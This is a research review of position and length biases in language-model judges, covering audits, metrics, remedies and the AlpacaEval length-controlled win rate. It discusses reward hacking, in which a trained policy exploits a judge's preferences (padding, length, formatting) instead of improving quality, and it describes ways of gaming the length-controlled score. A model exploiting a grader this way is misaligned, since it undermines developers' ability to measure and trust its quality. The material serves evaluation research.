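# Recurring biases of language-model judges, and whether trained models can exploit them

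## How language models judge, and what counts as a bias

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models. A developer writes a prompt that contains a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and the judge returns a verdict, such as which of two answers is better or a score out of ten. Developers use these verdicts to rank models. They also use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model, usually called the policy, writes answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well.

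Besides quality, a language-model judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first (position bias), how long an answer is (length bias), its formatting and tone (style bias), and whether the judge itself or a related model wrote it (self-preference and family preference). On a leaderboard, such a bias puts some models a few places too high. The consequences are more serious in training, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score, and it can do that by supplying the favoured feature instead of a better answer. How far this happens is an empirical question, and the quality of the evidence depends on how bias is defined and measured.

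### The 2023 starting point

The practice took its present form in 2023, when the available tests had begun to prove inadequate for chatbots. Multiple-choice benchmarks could not grade open-ended answers, automatic comparison with a reference text worked badly, and human grading was slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could replace human graders. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions divided evenly among eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of those answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, also judged the pairs.

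Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of votes, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. Its agreement with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous models, was similar, at 87%. The use of language-model judges then spread quickly. But GPT-4's agreement with the experts ranged from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The average therefore overstates how reliable a judge is on close calls, where an irrelevant feature can most easily change the verdict.

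### Ways of asking for a verdict

Here are two answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" The first is "At about 70 °C, because the air pressure up there is only a third of that at sea level." The second is "Water boils at 100 °C."

A pairwise judge receives two answers and names the better one or declares a tie, while a pointwise judge receives a single answer and scores it. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models (15 pairs for six models, 1,770 for sixty). Pointwise judging requires fewer judgments, but they note that it can miss small differences between two good answers, and its scores tend to shift when a developer changes the judge model. Reward models, the older tool, also work pointwise. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges,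 describes them as scoring each response independently, with the higher-scoring response counted as the preferred one.

A rubric divides the verdict into separate criteria. For the Everest question, there might be two: the answer gives a temperature close to 70 °C, and it attributes this to low air pressure. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the judge answers each criterion with one word, yes or no, and the software reads the probability of each word, which carries more information than the word alone. The judge in *ActReview* (2026), a project that trains models to write peer reviews, instead gives each requirement an integer from 1 to 5. The software rescales these scores to a range from 0 to 1 and combines them using each requirement's weight.

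Reference-based judging adds a reference answer to the prompt, here the correct temperature and the reason for it, so the judge can compare answers against it instead of solving the problem. These forms can be combined. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a setup in which a model first turns each reference answer into a rubric, and the judge then scores against the rubric without access to the reference.

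### From verdict to reward

To train a model on a judge's verdict, a developer needs to express it as a number. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* also contains about the simplest case. A fixed judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, receives the prompt, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10. The software rescales this score to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the reward. The number can also come from comparisons. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge receives a rubric and several of the policy's answers to one query, and selects a fixed number of winners.

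Many of these experiments train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and a reward model or judge scores each one. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per group, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* eight, and *Rethinking Reward Supervision* four. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as depending entirely on the answer's value relative to its peers from the same prompt. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Earlier methods needed a second network, often as large as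 the policy, to estimate what score to expect, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

If four answers score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the adjustment gives the last one about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If a judge is too generous by the same amount to every answer, the subtraction removes the excess. But a preference for a feature that only some answers in the group have still affects the result. Because of the division, scores of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62 also become +1.7 and −0.6, so a slight bias can have as much effect as a real difference in quality when the answers are otherwise nearly equal, as answers from one policy to one question often are.

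*R3* (2025), a study of reward models that write out their reasoning, found that GRPO mostly did worse than a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The study attributes the gap to poorly calibrated scores making the advantages noisy or biased. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

### What makes an effect a bias

A judge has a bias when a feature that should not count systematically changes its verdict, with quality held fixed. For example, if headings should not earn points, a judge has a style bias when putting the correct Everest answer under a bold heading, with no other change, raises its score, and the same is true of most other answers.

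Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the idea as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking, in their terms, is what happens when training drives up the bias term while true quality stagnates or falls.

Noise is variation with no fixed direction, as when a judge reaches different verdicts on the same pair on different runs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces the effect of any one model's errors by having several frontier models score each criterion and training a smaller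 judge on the median score. Neither taking a median nor repeating the judgment removes a preference that all the models share. Norman and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first answer, which would have perfect repeatability and the largest possible position bias. The distinction matters over a long training run because noise partly cancels out, while a bias pushes the policy the same way at every step.

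Lack of skill is a different failing from bias. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to work out its own solution before grading, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then put that solution into the prompt as a reference. This improvement would be surprising if GPT-4 simply favoured some surface feature of the wrong answers. Newer judges are far more capable, but their skill is still uneven. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) concludes that frontier models can check rubrics at scale, but that their reliability varies with the domain and the type of criterion. The two failings can overlap, because a judge that cannot check a proof may rely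 on how confident the proof sounds, which makes its errors systematic.

Some of a judge's preferences are justified. A reader who wants to follow a recipe may reasonably prefer numbered steps to a paragraph, and a judge that agrees is tracking quality. Whether a feature "should not count" therefore depends partly on the task, and asking people can make the decision less arbitrary. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed human readers 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose, and treated as bias the part of a judge's preference that the readers did not share. The approach is sound, but the study relied on only two readers, one of them Soumik, after a third volunteer had chosen the first answer all 30 times. Human preference is also an imperfect standard because people have some of the same biases as model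 judges, including position bias. For mathematics or code, correctness is a better standard.

We can see only a judge's total score, not the separate terms that add up to it. If a judge gives a short answer 6 points and a longer version 8, the scores don't show whether the extra sentences supplied a missing explanation or were padding that the judge liked. The suspect features are often ones that good answers have, since detail takes words and structure helps a reader find things. It is also hard to separate one bias from another. Each model writes at a typical length, in a typical layout and tone, so a preference for that model's answers might be a preference for any of these. Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for self-preference, and noted that one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

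The sum is also a simplification. In Wang and colleagues' version, the bias term depends only on the answer's text. Position bias depends on where the answer appears in the prompt, so pairwise judging needs another term for position. The bonus for a tidy layout may also differ between a proof and a poem.

### Controlled pairs and correlations

Researchers have dealt with this in two main ways. The first is to build pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, so that quality is equal by design and any consistent preference must come from that feature. The second is to take ordinary model-written answers and measure how strongly the verdicts correlate with the feature. Soumik's audit uses the first method, and the audit by Norman and colleagues uses the second for length.

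Soumik wrote 50 questions covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and instruction following, and from these and some additional material assembled 375 pairs.

| Pairs | Number | What differs | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 50 | Nothing; the same text appears twice | Tie |
| Length, expansion | 50 | A short answer and a version expanded without new facts | Tie |
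| Length, truncation | 25 | A full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% | The full answer |
| Style | 100 | Markdown and plain prose; 50 pairs, each in both orders | Tie |
| Model origin | 150 | Answers by two different models | Tie |

Five judges compared the answers between April and June 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. For each bias, Soumik took the share of pairs in which a judge chose the answer with the suspect feature and subtracted the share in which it chose the other answer. The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, a judge that picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10 and declares a tie in 10 scores +0.4 for length. A score of zero doesn't distinguish a judge that always declares a tie from one that picks each side half the time.

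Controlled pairs can fail to isolate the feature being tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expanded answers, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expansion" was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored the pairs by actual length. The model-origin pairs are not strictly controlled, because two models that answer the same question independently can differ in accuracy or completeness. Treating those pairs as ties is therefore an assumption. Padding that a model writes on request may also differ from the padding in real answers.

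Natural answers avoid that artificiality, but their length may be correlated with their quality. Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. If longer answers in the sample tend to be better, even an unbiased judge will show a positive correlation. A judge that favors length may show no correlation if the longer answers tend to be worse. A correlation near zero is therefore evidence against length bias only if we already know how length and quality are related in that set of answers.

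Position is the exception, because an experimenter can swap the order of two natural answers without changing the wording or quality of either. Norman and colleagues did this.

Their audit, much the larger of the two, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The judges came from nine providers by the paper's count, though its list of models names ten. The oldest judges date from spring 2024, and the newest, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been released only weeks before the audit. The test material came from three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons with expert votes from MT-Bench, 350 items with objectively correct labels from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench.

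Norman and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human or objective labels on all three benchmarks. On MT-Bench and JudgeBench, they also had most of the judges repeat each comparison three to five times in both orders. They measured position and length bias only on MT-Bench, with a single grading prompt. To keep the judges comparable, they turned off or reduced the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the figures may not hold for a judge that reasons at length before deciding.

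### Correcting agreement for chance

The claim that a judge "agrees with humans 85% of the time" needs some unpacking. Two graders who chose at random between two options would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement.

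Chance agreement explains only part of the drop. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (A, B or tie), so chance agreement is about one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.78. The rest of the drop seems to come from ties. The 85% excludes every pair that the human grader called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. Ties are common, making up 97 of the 400 MT-Bench labels that Soumik sampled. The 2023 figures fit this reading. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4's agreement with the experts fell from 85% to 66%, which gives a kappa of about 0.49 by the same formula. Soumik's best judge configuration, with ties counted in both numbers, reached 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549.

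A kappa near 0.5 is no worse than the human experts' agreement with each other, which was 63% with ties counted, or a kappa of about 0.45. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects how hard it is to tell whether two decent answers are tied. Kappa also doesn't measure whether a judge's errors favour one kind of answer. A judge whose errors are evenly spread can have the same kappa as one whose errors all favour the longer answer, but a policy can learn to exploit only the second.

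## Position bias

When a judge compares two answers, its verdict may depend on which one it reads first. Researchers test for this by showing the judge each pair in both orders, and they summarise the result as either a slot preference or a flip rate. Slot preference is how far the overall share of verdicts for the answer shown first departs from one half. Flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.

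The two can disagree completely. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, must always pick a winner, and flips on 40 of them. In 20 of those it chooses the first answer both times, and in the other 20 the second. It has then picked the first slot in exactly 100 of its 200 verdicts, so its slot preference is zero although its flip rate is 40%. If all 40 had gone to the first answer, the flip rate would be the same and the slot preference 0.20. For a judge that cannot declare a tie:

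slot preference = |share of pairs flipping to the first slot − share flipping to the second| / 2

Slot preference therefore cannot exceed half the flip rate, and it can be zero at any flip rate. Slot preference shows whether one slot has an advantage overall. Anyone who relies on single verdicts needs the flip rate, because a judge that flips on a pair has been wrong about it at least once.

### Close calls

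The most detailed study of the older judges is *Judging the Judges* by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), which shares its main title with Soumik's paper. It covers over 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges on 22 tasks, using answers by about 40 models to questions from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-development benchmark. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each changed their verdict on 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped, GPT-4o on 24% and Claude 3 Haiku on 43%. On DevBench, Haiku did so on 77%, usually choosing whichever answer came second. The direction of the bias also changed with the task. On MT-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position and GPT-4 was nearly even, but on DevBench Sonnet leaned towards the second answer and GPT-4 towards the first.

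Answer length had little to do with position bias. Differences in quality mattered much more, and judges flipped most when the two answers were about equally good. That result is partly built into the method, because Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate against a fixed opponent was from one half, and they counted each flipped pair as half a win. A model whose comparisons all flipped would therefore have a win rate of exactly one half and a measured quality gap of zero, however good its answers were.

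Later work supports the finding without that circularity. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and held every summary to about a tenth of the article's length. The summaries of each article were nearly paraphrases of each other. Four judges that had to pick a winner flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. But within this set, the pairs that flipped were barely more similar in wording or meaning than the pairs that didn't, so similarity is of little use for predicting which verdicts will flip.

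### The 2026 measurements

In the audit by Norman and colleagues, slot preference on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 to 0.192 across 21 judges. The lowest figure belongs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its cheaper sibling, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.125, so a judge's developer is a poor guide to its position bias. For 17 of the judges there are also flip rates and a measure of repeatability, on which 1 means identical verdicts every time the judge sees the same prompt. Six of them show the range:

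| Judge | Slot preference (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) | Repeatability (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

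MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flip (change their verdict when the two answers swap places) on almost the same share of MT-Bench pairs, but their slot preferences differ about tenfold. The average flip rate rises from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions, but the two strongest judges flip less often on JudgeBench.

The slot preferences and flip rates in the table are not quite consistent. A slot preference of 0.192 should require a flip rate of at least 38%, but nine of the 17 judges have flip rates below the minimum their slot preferences imply. This may be because Norman and colleagues took the two figures from separate sets of runs, and because MT-Bench allows ties. If ties count towards the total, a judge that often declares ties will choose the first slot less than half the time without favouring the second. I would trust the flip rates more than the slot preferences.

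Soumik found far less position bias. On the 50 pairs in which the same text appeared twice, none of the five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured either slot by more than 0.04. But such a test may reveal little, because a judge can easily see that two texts are identical, and these judges could declare a tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash called every identical pair a tie, in 1,200 and 400 comparisons respectively, although both had shown marked order effects on pairs where only one answer displayed citations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order effect depends on the citations. But it may equally depend on any difference between the answers, because their control removes every difference at once.

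Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax's M2 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer is often more superficially appealing. More accurate judges flipped less, meaning they changed their verdict less often when the order of the two answers was swapped. The correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957. The smallest Qwen3 model flipped on 32% of pairs and the MiniMax models on 12% to 15%. MiniMax M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still flipped on 14.7%. Because the eight judges come from only two families, the correlation largely reflects the difference between those families. It is also partly built into the measures, because each pair has one right answer, so a judge that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders.

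These results are compatible because they measure different things on different pairs. MiniMax M2.7 appears in two of the studies and flips on 15% to 18% of pairs on all three benchmarks, with a slot preference of only 0.02. A judge like this could also pass Soumik's test by calling every identical pair a tie. Its errors would favour neither slot overall, but about one verdict in six would still depend on the order.

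### Consistent but biased

In Norman and colleagues' audit, Qwen 3 8B has the strongest preference for answers in a particular position and also the highest repeatability. This makes it a milder version of a judge that always picks the first answer. Repeat runs keep the answers in the same order, so only swapping them can expose the bias.

Low randomness settings do not fully explain why judges repeat their verdicts when the order stays the same. When Shi and colleagues repeated their judgments at temperature 1, GPT-4o still gave the same verdict on MT-Bench almost every time, but it flipped on 24% of pairs when the order changed. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common verdict in 90% of repeated runs, but kept the same winner after a swap on only 23% of pairs. Some flips are noise, however. MiniMax M2.7 has the lowest repeatability of the 17 judges, so a second run in the original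 order would also have changed some of its verdicts.

### Why order affects the verdict

Two parts of the transformer, the type of network behind these judges, make the order of answers matter. The causal mask lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw only on the tokens before it, so the first answer can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. Position encodings give the model the tokens' relative positions. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that the mask biases deep networks towards early text, because each layer builds on representations that already contain information from the early tokens. Encodings that weaken attention over distance counteract this bias, but only partly.

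In theory, a deep network built from attention alone would, in the limit, attend only to its first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that large models don't do this and proposes that the reason lies in their residual connections, which carry each token's own information from layer to layer.

Some experimental evidence supports the role of the mask. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists. A recurrent network, which also reads strictly from left to right, recalled the start of a list best, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, showed no such advantage. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) changes the mechanism. Its method, PINE, lets separate documents in a prompt attend to each other in both directions and assigns their positions by importance instead of order. The model's internal state then provably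 stays the same whatever order the documents are in. PINE requires access to a model's internals, so outside developers cannot use it on closed models.

All this helps explain why order can affect a judge's choice, but it is less help in explaining which position a judge will favor. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 saw pairs of summaries in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned heavily towards the second summary in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in model responses, most judges leaned towards the second version, but Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first.

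The layout of the prompt accounts for some of this variation. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries and tested each pair in both orders. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was in the first position both times on 52% of pairs, and whichever was in the second on 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. Judges favoured the position next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout.

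Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot tell which answer is better. This fits the larger effect on close calls, but it does not explain every case. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. Judges often chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. When the more capable judges were right in only one order, their explanation identified the flaw in over 86% of cases, so they were not just guessing. The order seems to have affected whether they noticed the flaw or gave it enough weight. It also changed the length of their reasoning, which suggests that letting a judge think before it answers does not remove the bias.

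### Judging in both orders

The standard remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and keep the verdict only if both runs agree. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie. This removes position preference from the final results, since a judge that always chose the first answer would produce only ties. Randomising the order of each pair does the same on average without a second call, but each individual verdict can still depend on the order of the answers.

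The second call doubles the cost and doesn't always improve accuracy. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, swapping raised agreement with human graders by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, and only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant. On LLMBar, swapping lowered agreement for all five judges, by up to 11.1 points for GPT-4o. One answer in each LLMBar pair is better, so a tie always counts as an error. Swapping turns a verdict that flips with the order into a tie, while a single call would have been right in one of the two orders.

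A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the correct label on only 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where they did not flip. The same study predicted flips from the judge's internal activations during a single run, which might let developers make the second call only for pairs where a flip is likely.

Ties are the larger difficulty. After swapping, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts in Soumik's tests were ties. A prompt that also asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 12.5%, and agreement with the human graders reached 69.5%, up from 58.0% without any remedy. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option to their basic prompt, disagreement between the two orders increased in six of eight settings, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.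 DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, but with the article first, its disagreement between orders still rose from 53% to 70%.

Combining a tie option with a written analysis of each summary before the comparison worked better. In judgments on separate criteria such as fluency and informativeness, this combination cut disagreement by 44% to 65%, but the judges consistently chose the same summary in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues distinguish ties that hide a difference people can see from ties between answers that people also consider equal. Only the first kind is a loss, and Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts with which to tell the two apart.

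Other methods try to correct the judge itself. *DIAL* (2026) estimates each judge's order effect statistically and removes it when combining verdicts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewards a judge for giving the same correct verdict in both orders. A policy in training can't exploit position bias, because the policy doesn't choose its slot, but the bias still makes the reward less reliable.

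Testing every order becomes impractical with longer lists, because three answers have six possible orders and five have 120. Shi and colleagues instead used a scheme in which each answer appears once in every position, so three answers need only three calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same winner in every order tested for 82% of pairs but only 67% of three-answer lists, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 70% to 34%. Some of the drop occurs because three orders give the winner more chances to change than two. The effect was small in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where judges ranked five answers and each slot's answer came first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time. With up to 160 options, however, the models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) concentrated their choices near the start of the list, even when the numbering ran backwards.

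*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when judges ranked a list directly and the least when they first compared the answers in pairs. But comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls for a group of eight answers and 4,032 for a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. Pointwise judging scores each answer separately and so avoids these comparisons, but order can still affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scoring a single answer against a rubric were sensitive to the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores. Averaging over about three random orders of those scores gave most of the achievable improvement in agreement with human graders.

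## Length bias

A judge has a length bias when it prefers longer or shorter answers by more than their content justifies. Whether a longer answer is better depends on what the extra words add. Take "At about 70 °C" as an answer to the question about boiling water on Everest. Restating it in other words is padding, so an unbiased judge should call the two versions a tie or slightly prefer the shorter one. Adding that the air pressure is only a third of that at sea level explains the answer, so a judge that prefers this version is responding to quality. Truncation removes content, so a judge should prefer a full answer to the same answer cut off halfway. A test that mixes these cases can show a strong preference for length in an unbiased judge.

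### The first measurements

To test whether judges prefer padded answers, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took answers that contained lists and repeated some of the items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the repetitive version more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

That made GPT-4 look nearly immune, but Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found a preference for length in ordinary answers. They had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, then asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and when the gap in length was large it almost always did. The longer answers might have been better, so the researchers also compared judges with human labels on a set of conversations. Their measure is the difference between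 two error rates:

length bias = error rate where people preferred the shorter answer − error rate where people preferred the longer one

A positive value means that the judge leans towards length more than people do. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

Mistakes in the human labels can inflate this measure, because people in this dataset also tended to prefer longer answers. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs and the labels are right 75% of the time. Then 44% of the labels that favour the shorter answer would be wrong, compared with 13% of those that favour the longer one. A judge that always picked the better answer would score 0.31, the difference between these error rates, so noisy labels could account for much of GPT-4's score.

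Even in 2023, the direction of length bias varied with the task. Saito and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 favoured short news summaries in judging faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it scored them one at a time.

### AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

Length became a practical problem on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A model's win rate is the average probability the judge gives to its answer being better. AlpacaEval's designers had randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people, like the judge, tended to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a developer could exploit the judge's preference. They told models either to be as concise as possible while still giving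 all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw → length-controlled win rate (%) | Default: raw → length-controlled | Detailed: raw → length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
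| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own default answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about the same by default, but asking Claude for detail put it almost nine percentage points ahead.

The length-controlled figures come from a logistic regression, which predicts the chance that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

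P(m wins) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ · tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s) + (ψm − ψb) · γx]

The logistic function turns the sum in brackets into a probability, and a sum of zero gives 50%. The θ values represent the general strength of the two models. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh makes enormous differences count little more than large ones. φ measures how much length helped a model, and the regression estimates it separately for each model. The last term adjusts for instructions that the baseline finds unusually hard or easy.

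Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions. If a model is exactly as strong as the baseline but its longer answers add 0.6 to the sum each time, its raw win rate is about 65% and its controlled win rate is 50%.

Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in the comparison the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. The June 2023 GPT-4 climbed 20 places, and several open models that wrote very long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

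A developer can still game the corrected score, for example by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to length and discounts them. When the researchers tried this on GPT-4's answers, a raw win rate of 3.7% became a controlled win rate of 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%. Ordinary changes in length also affect the controlled score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the length it asked one model for, and the model's controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%.

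The regression also can't separate padding from useful detail, because it removes whatever part of a model's success correlates with length. Concise GPT-4 Turbo's score of 41.9% may still reflect some length bias, or its short answers may have left out useful detail.

### Two audits of the same judges

The two 2026 audits seem to contradict each other on length. On Soumik's controlled pairs, three of the five judges favoured padded answers, whereas Norman and colleagues found a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges on the natural answers in MT-Bench. All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21:

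| Judge | Padded pairs (+1 = always the longer answer) | Chose the full answer over the truncated one | Length correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.0035 |

(One line of Soumik's paper still reports a preference for concise answers in every model, left over from an earlier calculation that went by slot instead of actual length.)

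With 50 padded pairs, the margin of error on each score could be as large as ±0.28. Llama's and Gemini Pro's preference for padding is therefore unlikely to be chance, but Claude's −0.12, a net difference of six pairs, may be. Claude's score also depended on the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, it rose to +0.06, and GPT-4o's rose to +0.26. All five judges could recognise the more complete answer in the truncated pairs, but a judge that simply preferred longer answers would also have passed that test.

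The same five models appear in both audits, so the choice of judges cannot explain the disagreement. Llama 3.3-70B has the strongest preference for padding and one of the smallest correlations.

The kind of statistic doesn't explain the discrepancy either. Zarei and colleagues calculated the same sort of correlation on news summaries, before limiting their length, and got about +0.25. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. Two of their four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B, were also in the audit by Norman and colleagues, where their correlations were 0.010 and 0.002.

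The remaining possible explanations are the answers, which certainly differ, and some detail of the calculation. All the summaries came from capable models and covered the same article, so a few more words could add a fact that changes the verdict. The models in MT-Bench are much less evenly matched, so quality decides many of the pairs. Its questions are also more varied, and a preference for length on one kind of question can cancel a preference for brevity on another. Norman and colleagues say that their measure follows the length-controlled AlpacaEval, but AlpacaEval's regression adjusts for the strength of each model, which a raw correlation does not do.

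Even so, it would be odd for length and verdict to be almost uncorrelated in all 21 judges, because people often prefer longer answers and these judges agree with the human experts on about 80% to 85% of the pairs that the experts did not call a tie. A mistake in the calculation could produce this pattern. The audit showed each pair in both orders, and swapping the answers reverses the sign of the length difference. If the software recorded which slot won but did not reverse that sign, every pair with a consistent winner would count once in each direction and cancel out, whatever the judge's bias. This is conjecture, but readers could check it against the raw verdicts once they are public. Until then, the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that length bias has gone.

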